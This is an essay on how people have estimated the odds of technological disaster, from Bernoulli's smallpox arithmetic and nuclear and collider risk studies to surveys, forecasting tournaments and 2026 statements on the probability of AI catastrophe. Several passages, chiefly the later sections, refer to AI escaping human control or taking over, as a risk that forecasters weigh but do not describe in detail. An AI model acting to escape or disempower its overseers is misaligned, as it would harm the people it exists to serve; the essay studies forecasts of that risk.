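In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers also signed it, among them Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. The following month Digital Market Reports covered the resignation of David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. He called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

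Inventors have warned about technology before. Norbert Wiener warned about automatic factories, and nuclear physicists warned about the bomb. Edison campaigned against alternating current, which his rival sold, so it is hard to separate his warnings from his commercial interest. Some critics suspect AI companies of a similar motive, since talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful and large firms may find strict rules easier to meet. Commercial interest is a weaker explanation for warnings from employees who resign, because they usually give up pay and influence. But the warnings are not independent evidence, because people who already thought AI might be dangerous founded several of the leading companies. They wanted careful people to build it first, and they hired others who agreed.

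It is hard to tell whether these warnings have made the public more worried. Concern jumped between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, a period that includes both the statement on extinction and ChatGPT's first eight months. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival", though people can be concerned about a disaster they think unlikely. When YouGov asked instead about any technology that "will cause the end of the human race", 41% were concerned. The public differs from many of the researchers about the main danger. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. People also have little faith in those giving the warnings, since 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

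### The fears that came true

Past fears that now look silly, such as radio addiction, are often cited but prove little about whether the alarm about AI is exaggerated, because whoever lists them knows which fears came true and can leave those out. British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers. In the 1920s American doctors warned that lead in petrol would poison the public, but companies went on selling leaded petrol for another half-century. The croppers' fears also came true. People also distinguish between new technologies. In 1999, large majorities thought the radio, the car and the computer had been changes for the better, but 63% thought nuclear weapons had been a change for the worse.

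Some fears look foolish only because people acted on them. Electric wires in city streets are safe today partly because deaths in the 1880s led to better wiring, and programmers spent years preventing the computer failures that many people expected in 2000. People can also overlook a serious harm, as early critics of the cotton gin did when they worried about a glut of cotton rather than about slavery.

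A fair test would collect every serious warning about new technologies, including forgotten ones, and count how many came true and how soon. It would still be a poor guide to warnings of human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record one that came true.

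## Did anyone give odds of disaster for inventions before AI?

Scientists and engineers gave odds of disaster for several inventions before AI. Daniel Bernoulli calculated the risks of smallpox inoculation in 1760, and twentieth-century experts estimated the odds of disaster from atomic bombs, nuclear power stations and particle colliders. Nobody seems to have done so for the cotton gin. Most of the older figures came from death records, equipment failures or the laws of physics, so critics could check them and found some mistakes.

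### Smallpox inoculation

Eighteenth-century doctors inoculated people by putting material from a smallpox sore into a small cut. The patient usually had a mild infection and became immune for life, but some patients died. Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician who had trained as a doctor, wanted to know whether the benefit was worth the risk. He wrote a memoir, *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox*, which Sally Blower republished with a commentary in 2004. The memoir uses the astronomer Edmond Halley's table of deaths to follow 1,300 newborns.

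Bernoulli assumed that each year smallpox infected one in eight of the people who had never had it, and that it killed one in eight of those it infected. The number of people of age x who have never had smallpox is then:

never infected = 8 × (number alive) / (7e^(x/8) + 1)

At age one, 1,000 of the children are alive and e^(1/8) is 1.133, so 896 of them have not yet had the disease. Bernoulli used this calculation to work out how many children smallpox killed each year. He then added those children back to the table and assumed they would die of other diseases at the usual rate. Without smallpox, the average lifespan would rise from 26 years 7 months to 29 years 9 months. If everyone were inoculated at birth and one in 200 died of it, which he considered the worst case, the average would still be 29 years 7 months. By the same arithmetic, inoculation would have lengthened the average lifespan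 unless it killed more than about one in nine.

In *Reflexions sur les avantages de l'inoculation*, a public address of April 1760, Bernoulli reported that a London hospital had lost 1 in 593 of its inoculated patients over four years. About 1 in 661 four-year-olds died in any fortnight anyway, so he argued that nobody had yet shown inoculation to be dangerous at all. This comparison was too generous to inoculation, because the hospital took patients of all ages, and in Halley's table people of 20 died at less than a third of the rate of four-year-olds.

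The mathematician Jean d'Alembert attacked the memoir that November. According to Trohler (2020), he objected that an average gain of two years, at some unknown time in the future, would not tempt anyone to risk dying at once. His objection was to using an average to decide what a person should do, not to the arithmetic. Physicists had much the same argument about particle colliders 240 years later.

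### Why nobody gave odds for the gin

Bernoulli's mathematics of smallpox risk was 33 years old when Whitney built his gin, but there were no data for applying it to the machine. Smallpox returned every few years and killed thousands, which was enough to estimate a death rate. A machine that extended slavery westward across the American South was a single event, and nobody had a list of similar machines from which to calculate a frequency, so any odds would have had to express a degree of belief.

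In the eighteenth century, people put odds on single events mainly to gamble on them. Londoners bet on wars, elections and the deaths of famous people, often by buying insurance policies, and in 1774 Parliament banned life insurance for buyers who had no stake in the life insured. People did not yet routinely use such odds to judge new machines. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave degrees of belief their modern mathematical basis only in the 1920s and 1930s.

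The main reason is probably that nobody expected a farm machine to cause a catastrophe. The recorded worries were about money. The harm also came from the gin working well, and it fell on people whose suffering the planters did not count as harm. Even a careful estimate of the gin's dangers would probably have covered only broken machine teeth and injured hands.

Later fears of technology were much larger, but people still didn't put numbers on them. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a newspaper essay called *Darwin among the Machines*. He predicted that machines would one day rule over people, and called for every machine to be destroyed. Butler thought no philosophical person could doubt the outcome, but he gave no date or odds.

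Butler's essay was unusual for its time. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* finds no popular fear of technological doom before the First World War, after which writers and politicians began to worry that new weapons would end civilisation. In 1932 the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin warned the British parliament of a war in which "European civilisation is wiped out, as it will be". Like Butler, he presented the outcome as certain. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as died in the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets.

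### Would an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

During the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might make the air burn. Enough heat would make nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy, which would heat the surrounding air, and the reaction might spread around the world. It could spread only if the hot air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost it as radiation. Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, calculated both rates and deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They always found that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it. They admitted that the air might burn in some more complicated way and recommended further work, but they gave no probability.

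The best-known number comes from a 1959 article in a Sunday newspaper supplement, in which the novelist Pearl Buck described an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's scientific leaders. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the world had been more than three in a million, and that the scientists calculated it was slightly less. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the physicists' analysis that would produce this figure. Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, because Compton never corrected the article, but this is weak evidence because Compton died only three years later. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview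 took place.

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, believed that Buck had misunderstood Compton. In 2000 he suggested to Kent that, alternatively, Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Either way, the figure was not calculated. Bethe himself held that "ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

Bethe was right about the air, but bomb designers could overlook a reaction. In 1954, Los Alamos scientists expected a test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, and it released 15 million. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that they had ignored the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The ignition calculation was much safer, because it allowed for large errors and did not have to predict exactly how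 much energy a bomb would release. But Bethe's conclusion that ignition was impossible still depended on the physicists having thought of every way the air could burn.

### The chance of a reactor meltdown

A nuclear reactor's core stays hot after the reactor shuts down, and without cooling water it can melt and release radioactive material. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to show that such an accident was very unlikely. The table shows some of the estimates from the next seventeen years, collected in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021).

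| Date | Method | Chance per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Poll of experts | About 1 in a million |
| Mid-1960s | Limited operating records | Up to 1 in 500 |
| Mid-1960s | Judgement, failure data and system diagrams | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| 1973 | Rough early estimate for the Reactor Safety Study | 1 in a million |
| 1974 | Fault trees, in the study's draft | 1 in 17,000 |

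Some of the estimates are for any core melt, and others are only for one that does serious harm outside the plant. But that can't explain why two estimates from the mid-1960s differ by a factor of at least 200,000. Even at the pessimistic end of its range, the more optimistic one implied that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had a single accident. The commission's staff considered that estimate useless.

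Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the Reactor Safety Study, which took three years, about 60 experts and $3 million. His team used fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back through the failures that would cause it. For example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, and the two failures are unrelated, both happen together once in 100,000 years. This method let the team estimate the odds of a meltdown, which engineers had never seen in a commercial reactor, from how often pipes, pumps and valves had failed.

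The multiplication is correct only if the parts fail independently. Suppose a pump and its backup each fail one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. But if one in ten of the main pump's failures has a cause that also disables the backup, such as an electrical fire, both fail about one time in 900. The team therefore had to look for shared causes. Most of the risk came from shared causes, small leaks and human error, rather than from the large pipe breaks that engineers had designed for.

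The study's estimate of 1 in 17,000 was nearly 60 times what the commission had expected. With the 72 reactors the United States had by early 1979, it implied a meltdown about once in 240 years. Most meltdowns would kill few people or none, and the public heard a more comforting number for serious accidents. The executive summary of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) compared their risk to that of a meteor hitting a city, about once in a million years.

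Critics attacked the study so fiercely that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor regulation, asked a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In 1978 the panel praised the study's use of fault trees but called some of its calculations "indefensible" and complained of the summary's "soothing tones", according to the NRC's short official history, *The Reactor Safety Study*. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that the panel could not tell whether Rasmussen's team had put the risk too high or too low, but was sure that they had "greatly understated the uncertainty". The NRC disowned the summary in January 1979.

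Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, after a valve stuck open and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. A small leak made worse by human error was the kind of accident Rasmussen's team had considered most likely, and the disaster restored the study's reputation. But Resources' *A Note on the Rasmussen Report* points out that the study seems to have left out the hydrogen bubble that formed in the reactor and caused days of alarm.

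Analysts have since disagreed about the estimate of 1 in 17,000. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report from the industry's side, argued that the study's results were probably 12 times too high, though it agreed that the margins of error were far too narrow. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper that compared the study with operating experience, concluded that the meltdown figure could not be too low. Later accidents suggest that it was too low. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 years in total, and at least five had suffered major meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 2,900 years of operation. The comparison is rough, because Chernobyl's design differed greatly from American ones and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Still, fault trees seem to have come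 within a factor of about six of the observed rate, while the old figure of one in a million was off by a factor of several hundred.

### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

In 1999 Brookhaven was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle of "strange matter" that could convert every nucleus it touched into more strange matter until it consumed the planet. Brookhaven asked four physicists to investigate. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), they reported that theory "firmly excluded" a catastrophe and that observations allowed them to "decisively rule out" a dangerous strangelet.

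The observations concerned the Moon, which cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting for 4.5 billion years. Some of those collisions resemble the ones in the collider. Suppose the Moon has been through the equivalent of 100,000 runs of the experiment, and each run has a probability p of producing a dangerous strangelet. The chance that the Moon would have survived is about e^(−100,000p). If p were 1 in 1,000, that chance would be practically zero, so the Moon's survival rules that out. But if p were 1 in 100,000, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. So its survival is evidence that p is not much above 1 in 100,000, but can't show that p is any smaller.

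The Brookhaven panel's most cautious upper limit on the chance of disaster, in the revised version of its report, was 1 in 100,000 for ten years of running. Less cautious assumptions gave much lower limits. A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used the number of exploding stars instead of the Moon and put its main limit at 1 in 50 million. It had good reason not to rely on the Moon, because a cosmic ray that hits the Moon would leave a strangelet moving so fast that it might do no harm, whereas two beams that meet head-on could leave one almost at rest. Kent (2000) reports in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that the Brookhaven panel later conceded that all limits of this kind could fail if strangelets had certain unlucky properties.

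Kent mainly criticised the physicists for treating these limits as reassuring without considering what was at stake. He multiplied each limit by the world's population, then about 6 billion. A 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone works out to an average of 120 deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance to 60,000. No government would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the CERN group called the multiplication "absurd", but it is a standard way to compare risks of different sizes. British rules on nuclear waste set a target of one in a million a year for a risk that might kill about five people. Kent applied the same standard to the world's population and arrived at a limit of 1 in 10^15 a year.

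Kent stressed that these figures are upper limits, not estimates, and that the real risk might well be zero. The physicists had been less careful. The CERN group wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but their limit adds up to about one expected catastrophe over that time. The first version of the Brookhaven report called a limit of about 1 in 10,000 "a comfortable margin of error". Its authors removed the phrase after Kent complained, but by then the government had approved the experiment, based partly on the original report.

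Ord and colleagues raised a deeper problem, that an expert's calculation gives the chance of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a real flaw in the physicists' reasoning. People could only ever observe that their own planet had survived, however dangerous the universe was, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than physicists had thought. By then RHIC had been running for five years. Tegmark and Bostrom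 corrected for the mistake and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year.

The weakness of this approach is that nobody knows the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, as Ord and colleagues admit. They use 1 in 1,000 only as an illustration, and a critic who chose one in a billion would get a negligible risk again. The result therefore depends on a degree of belief, even though the calculation began with cosmic rays. Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments, so that one can hold if another fails. They approve of a 2008 study of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's bigger machine, for doing this. The study gave no probability of disaster, but argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate, and that if they didn't, dense stars would already have shown the damage.

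Both colliders have run without harm, but this hardly tests the risk estimates, because RHIC would almost certainly have run safely even if the risk had been as high as 1 in 100,000.

### Odds from judgement alone

A few people gave odds without calculating them. President Kennedy later put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "between one out of three and even", according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. Historians have repeated the figure since, though nobody can tell whether it was right.

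The closest precedent for the figures about AI may be the odds given for the year 2000 computer problem. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so in January 2000 they might have read the year as 1900 and failed. Edward Yardeni, the chief economist at Deutsche Bank's securities business in New York, published odds of 40% in late 1997 that these failures would cause a global recession, and raised them to 70% during 1998. He compared the problem to the oil shortage of 1973, with information in short supply instead of oil, but he had no record of earlier failures on this scale, so the 70% was a judgement.

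Very little went wrong, and the world economy grew strongly in 2000. That doesn't prove Yardeni's odds unreasonable. An event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten, and companies and governments had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, partly in response to such warnings. But countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, which suggests that 70% was too high even before the repairs.

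### What is new about the odds for AI

People gave odds of technological disaster before AI, sometimes without data, but many more people give them now. A panel of four physicists assessed the risk from the Brookhaven collider, and one economist's odds dominated the discussion of a recession in 2000. For AI, thousands of researchers have answered surveys on extreme outcomes, and company heads, professional forecasters and members of the public also give their own figures.

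Estimates of the odds of an AI catastrophe also cover a much wider range of outcomes. Rasmussen's team considered a melted core and the collider physicists considered a runaway strangelet, both definite physical events. An AI catastrophe could mean human extinction, a permanent loss of control or a very large number of deaths, and each could happen in many ways. Two people who both say 10% may therefore have different events in mind.

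AI forecasters can't settle the question with a calculation like the energy balance for the atmosphere, because no known law predicts what a very capable system will try to do. They also have no good failure data. Researchers record cases of AI systems misbehaving, but nobody knows how often a small failure would grow into a disaster. A forecaster can divide the path to disaster into steps, as in a fault tree, but still has to guess the probability of each one.

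The figures for AI are much higher. Earlier, officials and physicists mostly published tiny probabilities to show that a project could go ahead, so even a small chance of a hidden mistake could outweigh the risk they had calculated. That matters far less for a researcher's forecast of 10%, because adding one in a million would barely change it. But critics have little to check in such a forecast and can usually only offer a different number. By contrast, Lewis's panel could tell Rasmussen which of his calculations were wrong, and Kent could show the collider physicists that their limits allowed far more risk than they had said.

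## Why do forecasters give probabilities for extreme AI outcomes, and what are they?

Published probabilities that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe range from nearly zero to 99%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, for the near-zero figure and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for the 99%. These figures are degrees of belief, which statisticians had worked out how to treat as probabilities by the 1950s. Hardly anyone applied the method to an AI catastrophe before the 2000s, and the public rarely heard the results before 2023. The figures differ partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they answered different questions.

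### Beliefs with a price

In 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey introduced the idea of pricing a belief as a bet. He and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti each showed why such beliefs should obey the rules of probability. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.3 to an AI catastrophe this century and 0.8 to no catastrophe. They would pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens, and $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $110 together, but only one pays out, so the buyer loses $10 whatever happens. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage extended the theory from bets to choices in general. He showed that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if they had a probability for every event.

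It is hard to bet on human extinction because nobody would be left to collect. One way around this is to pay the pessimist first, as the economist Bryan Caplan did in 2017. He gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to kill everyone, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. But such a bet is a poor measure of what someone believes, because its appeal also depends on how much they want the money now.

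The theory made it respectable to give a probability for something that had never happened, but it was complete decades before probabilities for AI outcomes became common, so it can't explain why they did. One early supporter, the statistician I. J. Good, applied it to AI. In 1965 he judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Klainerman (2026) notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that Good called such a machine the last invention people need make, provided they could keep it under control. Good did not give a probability that they would fail to control it.

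### How giving odds became a habit

In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. When a colleague later asked them what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Numerical probabilities avoid this ambiguity and make it possible to score forecasts against what happens.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested forecasters in a tournament that began in 2011 and was funded by an American intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events, most of them due within about a year. Tetlock's team compared the answers with what happened and called the most accurate 2% of people superforecasters. Metaculus, a public website that opened in 2015, lets anyone give probabilities for future events, including human extinction. In March 2026, its users' mean probability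 of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points, according to the updated text of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

These tournaments are probably the main reason specialists now give probabilities so readily. Tetlock helped found the Forecasting Research Institute, which has run several of the largest exercises on AI risk. But superforecasters earn that title through accurate forecasts on questions that are settled within months, and the tournaments lent credibility to forecasts of extreme AI outcomes, which are very different.

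Philosophers and scientists had meanwhile begun to study human extinction. John Leslie put the chance of it happening within five centuries at 30% in *The End of the World* (1996). The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that putting the chance of an existential disaster below 25% would be misguided. A year later the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century.

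The best-known estimates are in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. He put the risk from AI that does not share human values at one in ten, compared with one in 30 for engineered pandemics, one in 1,000 for nuclear war and one in 10,000 for all natural risks. He started from surveys in which AI researchers gave about even odds that machines would outperform people at almost every task within a century. His estimate for AI therefore implies about a one in five chance of catastrophe if machines reach that level. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low.

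Ord's one in six is the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That includes outcomes some people would survive, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable tyranny. *The Economics of p(doom)* quotes the figure as a probability of extinction, which is a narrower outcome and so must be less likely.

### P(doom)

P(doom) is shorthand for the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. The term comes from the rationalists, an online community whose members try to reason more carefully and often attach probabilities to their beliefs, and some AI researchers used it too. According to the encyclopedia article *P(doom)*, it became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of the risks. That December, Business Insider India's *What's your (p)doom?*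 (2023) described it as a morbid question circulating in the technology industry.

The name "p(doom)" made the figures easy to quote, but they are hard to compare because it can mean different things. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post on a rationalist forum, lists several meanings. One is the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, and another is the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years. A third assumes that someone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of the mental work people do, and covers only what happens soon afterwards.

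The rationalists popularised the practice more than they started it, since Bostrom was already surveying AI researchers about catastrophe in 2012. It spread when it did more because of ChatGPT and GPT-4 than because of its name. The chance of disaster from a machine that nobody could build had interested mainly philosophers, but it became news once hundreds of millions of people had talked to something like that machine. People could also express the worry without a probability, as company heads did in 2023 when they signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*.

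Officials and companies now have to make decisions about AI, which creates some demand for probabilities. *The Economics of p(doom)*, for example, tries to find the highest risk that a well-meaning planner should accept in return for faster economic growth. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting?* (2026) recommends that anyone who has to act under uncertainty give odds and update them as information arrives. But Sarma and colleagues find that decision-makers have historically made little use of forecasts. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a given policy would change that chance, so Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts that depend on what people do. They also point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds. Government demand probably explains little of why forecasters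 have given probabilities so far, though it may shape the questions they answer next.

### What AI researchers answered

Bostrom and Vincent Müller sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and published the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016). They asked how machines that could do most human jobs would affect humanity in the long run. On average, the 170 people who replied gave an 18% chance to an outcome the questionnaire called "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The average was 24% among people who had attended conferences on general AI, and 8% among those on a list of the field's hundred most cited authors.

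In the best-known survey, conducted in late 2023, AI Impacts, which also studied the cotton gin, collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked about catastrophe in four ways and showed each researcher only some of the questions.

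| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Machines that outperform people at every task turn out extremely bad for humanity | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

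The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. On the question with 1,321 answers, half of the researchers gave 5% or less. For the mean to reach 16.2%, the other half must have given about 27 to 32% on average. A newspaper that reports the mean can therefore give a very different impression of the survey from one that reports the median.

Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, because it is only one of those routes. But its mean estimate was 3.2 points higher, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. The estimate was probably higher because a specific account of how things go wrong makes disaster easier to imagine.

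The question about machines that outperform people produced the lowest mean, even though it told researchers to assume that such machines would exist, which should have raised their answers. The mean was apparently lower because researchers had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and people who have to leave room for good outcomes leave less for disaster. Of these researchers, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

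Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports a suspicion that the project's funders influenced its questions. Some of the funders belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has paid for campaigns about extinction from AI. Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern.

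In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticised the practice of asking for probabilities and deliberately took a different approach in their 2024 survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Their sample was larger but not clearly better, since AI Impacts' *FAQ* puts the survey's response rate at 4%.

Who is asked can matter more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question the AI researchers had answered. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5% and the median was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median. Most of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend, though the organisers also changed the wording slightly and asked at least two years later.

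In a 2023 survey, 35% of AI researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In a later survey, which Sandle (2026) describes in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ, but the results suggest that researchers have become more worried since 2023.

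### Tournaments and expert panels

From June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. Prizes went to accurate forecasts and to arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

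The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups' estimates differed by a larger factor for AI. According to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of catastrophe from AI and a 3% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 2.1% and 0.38%. The experts' estimate for extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'.

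The organisers had hoped that discussion would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that it did not, even though participants could win money by persuading each other. The experts were also an unusual group, since 42% had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some may have studied AI risk because they were already worried about it.

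The Forecasting Research Institute then held a longer discussion among 22 people chosen because they disagreed, which it describes in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The worried participants, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Because of how participants were selected, this gap of more than 160-fold can't be used to measure how far experts in general disagree.

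More recent figures come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys 339 experts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists, a broader group than AI researchers alone. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel answered questions about catastrophe, using the tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity. The institute asked the experts to assume either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' median probabilities of an AI-related catastrophe, from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

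| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a fivefold increase in risk, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Each row assumes a different pace of progress, so an overall forecast depends on how likely each pace is. Someone who gave rapid progress a one in four chance, and otherwise expected slow progress, would put the risk by 2100 at 4% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%). By late 2026, AI agents were already doing more than a capable assistant would, but robots were far from matching the best people at physical work, so actual progress probably falls between the two scenarios.

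The panel's 10%, which assumes rapid progress, is slightly below the 12% that AI experts gave in a 2022 tournament, before ChatGPT. Different people answered, and the tournament's experts did not have to assume any particular speed of progress, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

Superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Their disagreement with the experts in 2022 was about how far a disaster would spread.

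A lower threshold for catastrophe can also make experts sound far more alarmed. In late 2025, 272 AI experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds, and could read each other's reasons and revise their ratings. They gave a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before, counting more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. The panel gave 1% for 2030 even with rapid progress, but its threshold was more than 800 million deaths.

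### What individuals said in 2026

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, several researchers published figures for the risk of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Shendruk (2026) quotes the post in *Stop trusting the extinction math* and objects that the number sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Shendruk then restates the estimate as a chance of extinction "by 2030", which is a much stronger claim. If the yearly risk were constant, 10% over ten years would mean only about 4% over the next four.

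The title of a Fox Business page described the "senior Anthropic official" as admitting that the risk was above 10%, as if Anthropic had measured it. The full headline of the article, McGreevy's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026), does include the ten-year period.

Klainerman, a mathematician who considers fears of extinction widely exaggerated, cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who expects governments to act could accept Williams's figure and still think extinction unlikely.

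Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, described the risk in words rather than as a probability. In September he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. In November, according to Forbes Australia, he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Like the analysts' "serious possibility" of 1951, "high risk" could stand for many different probabilities, and some people would call even 5% high for a disaster of this size.

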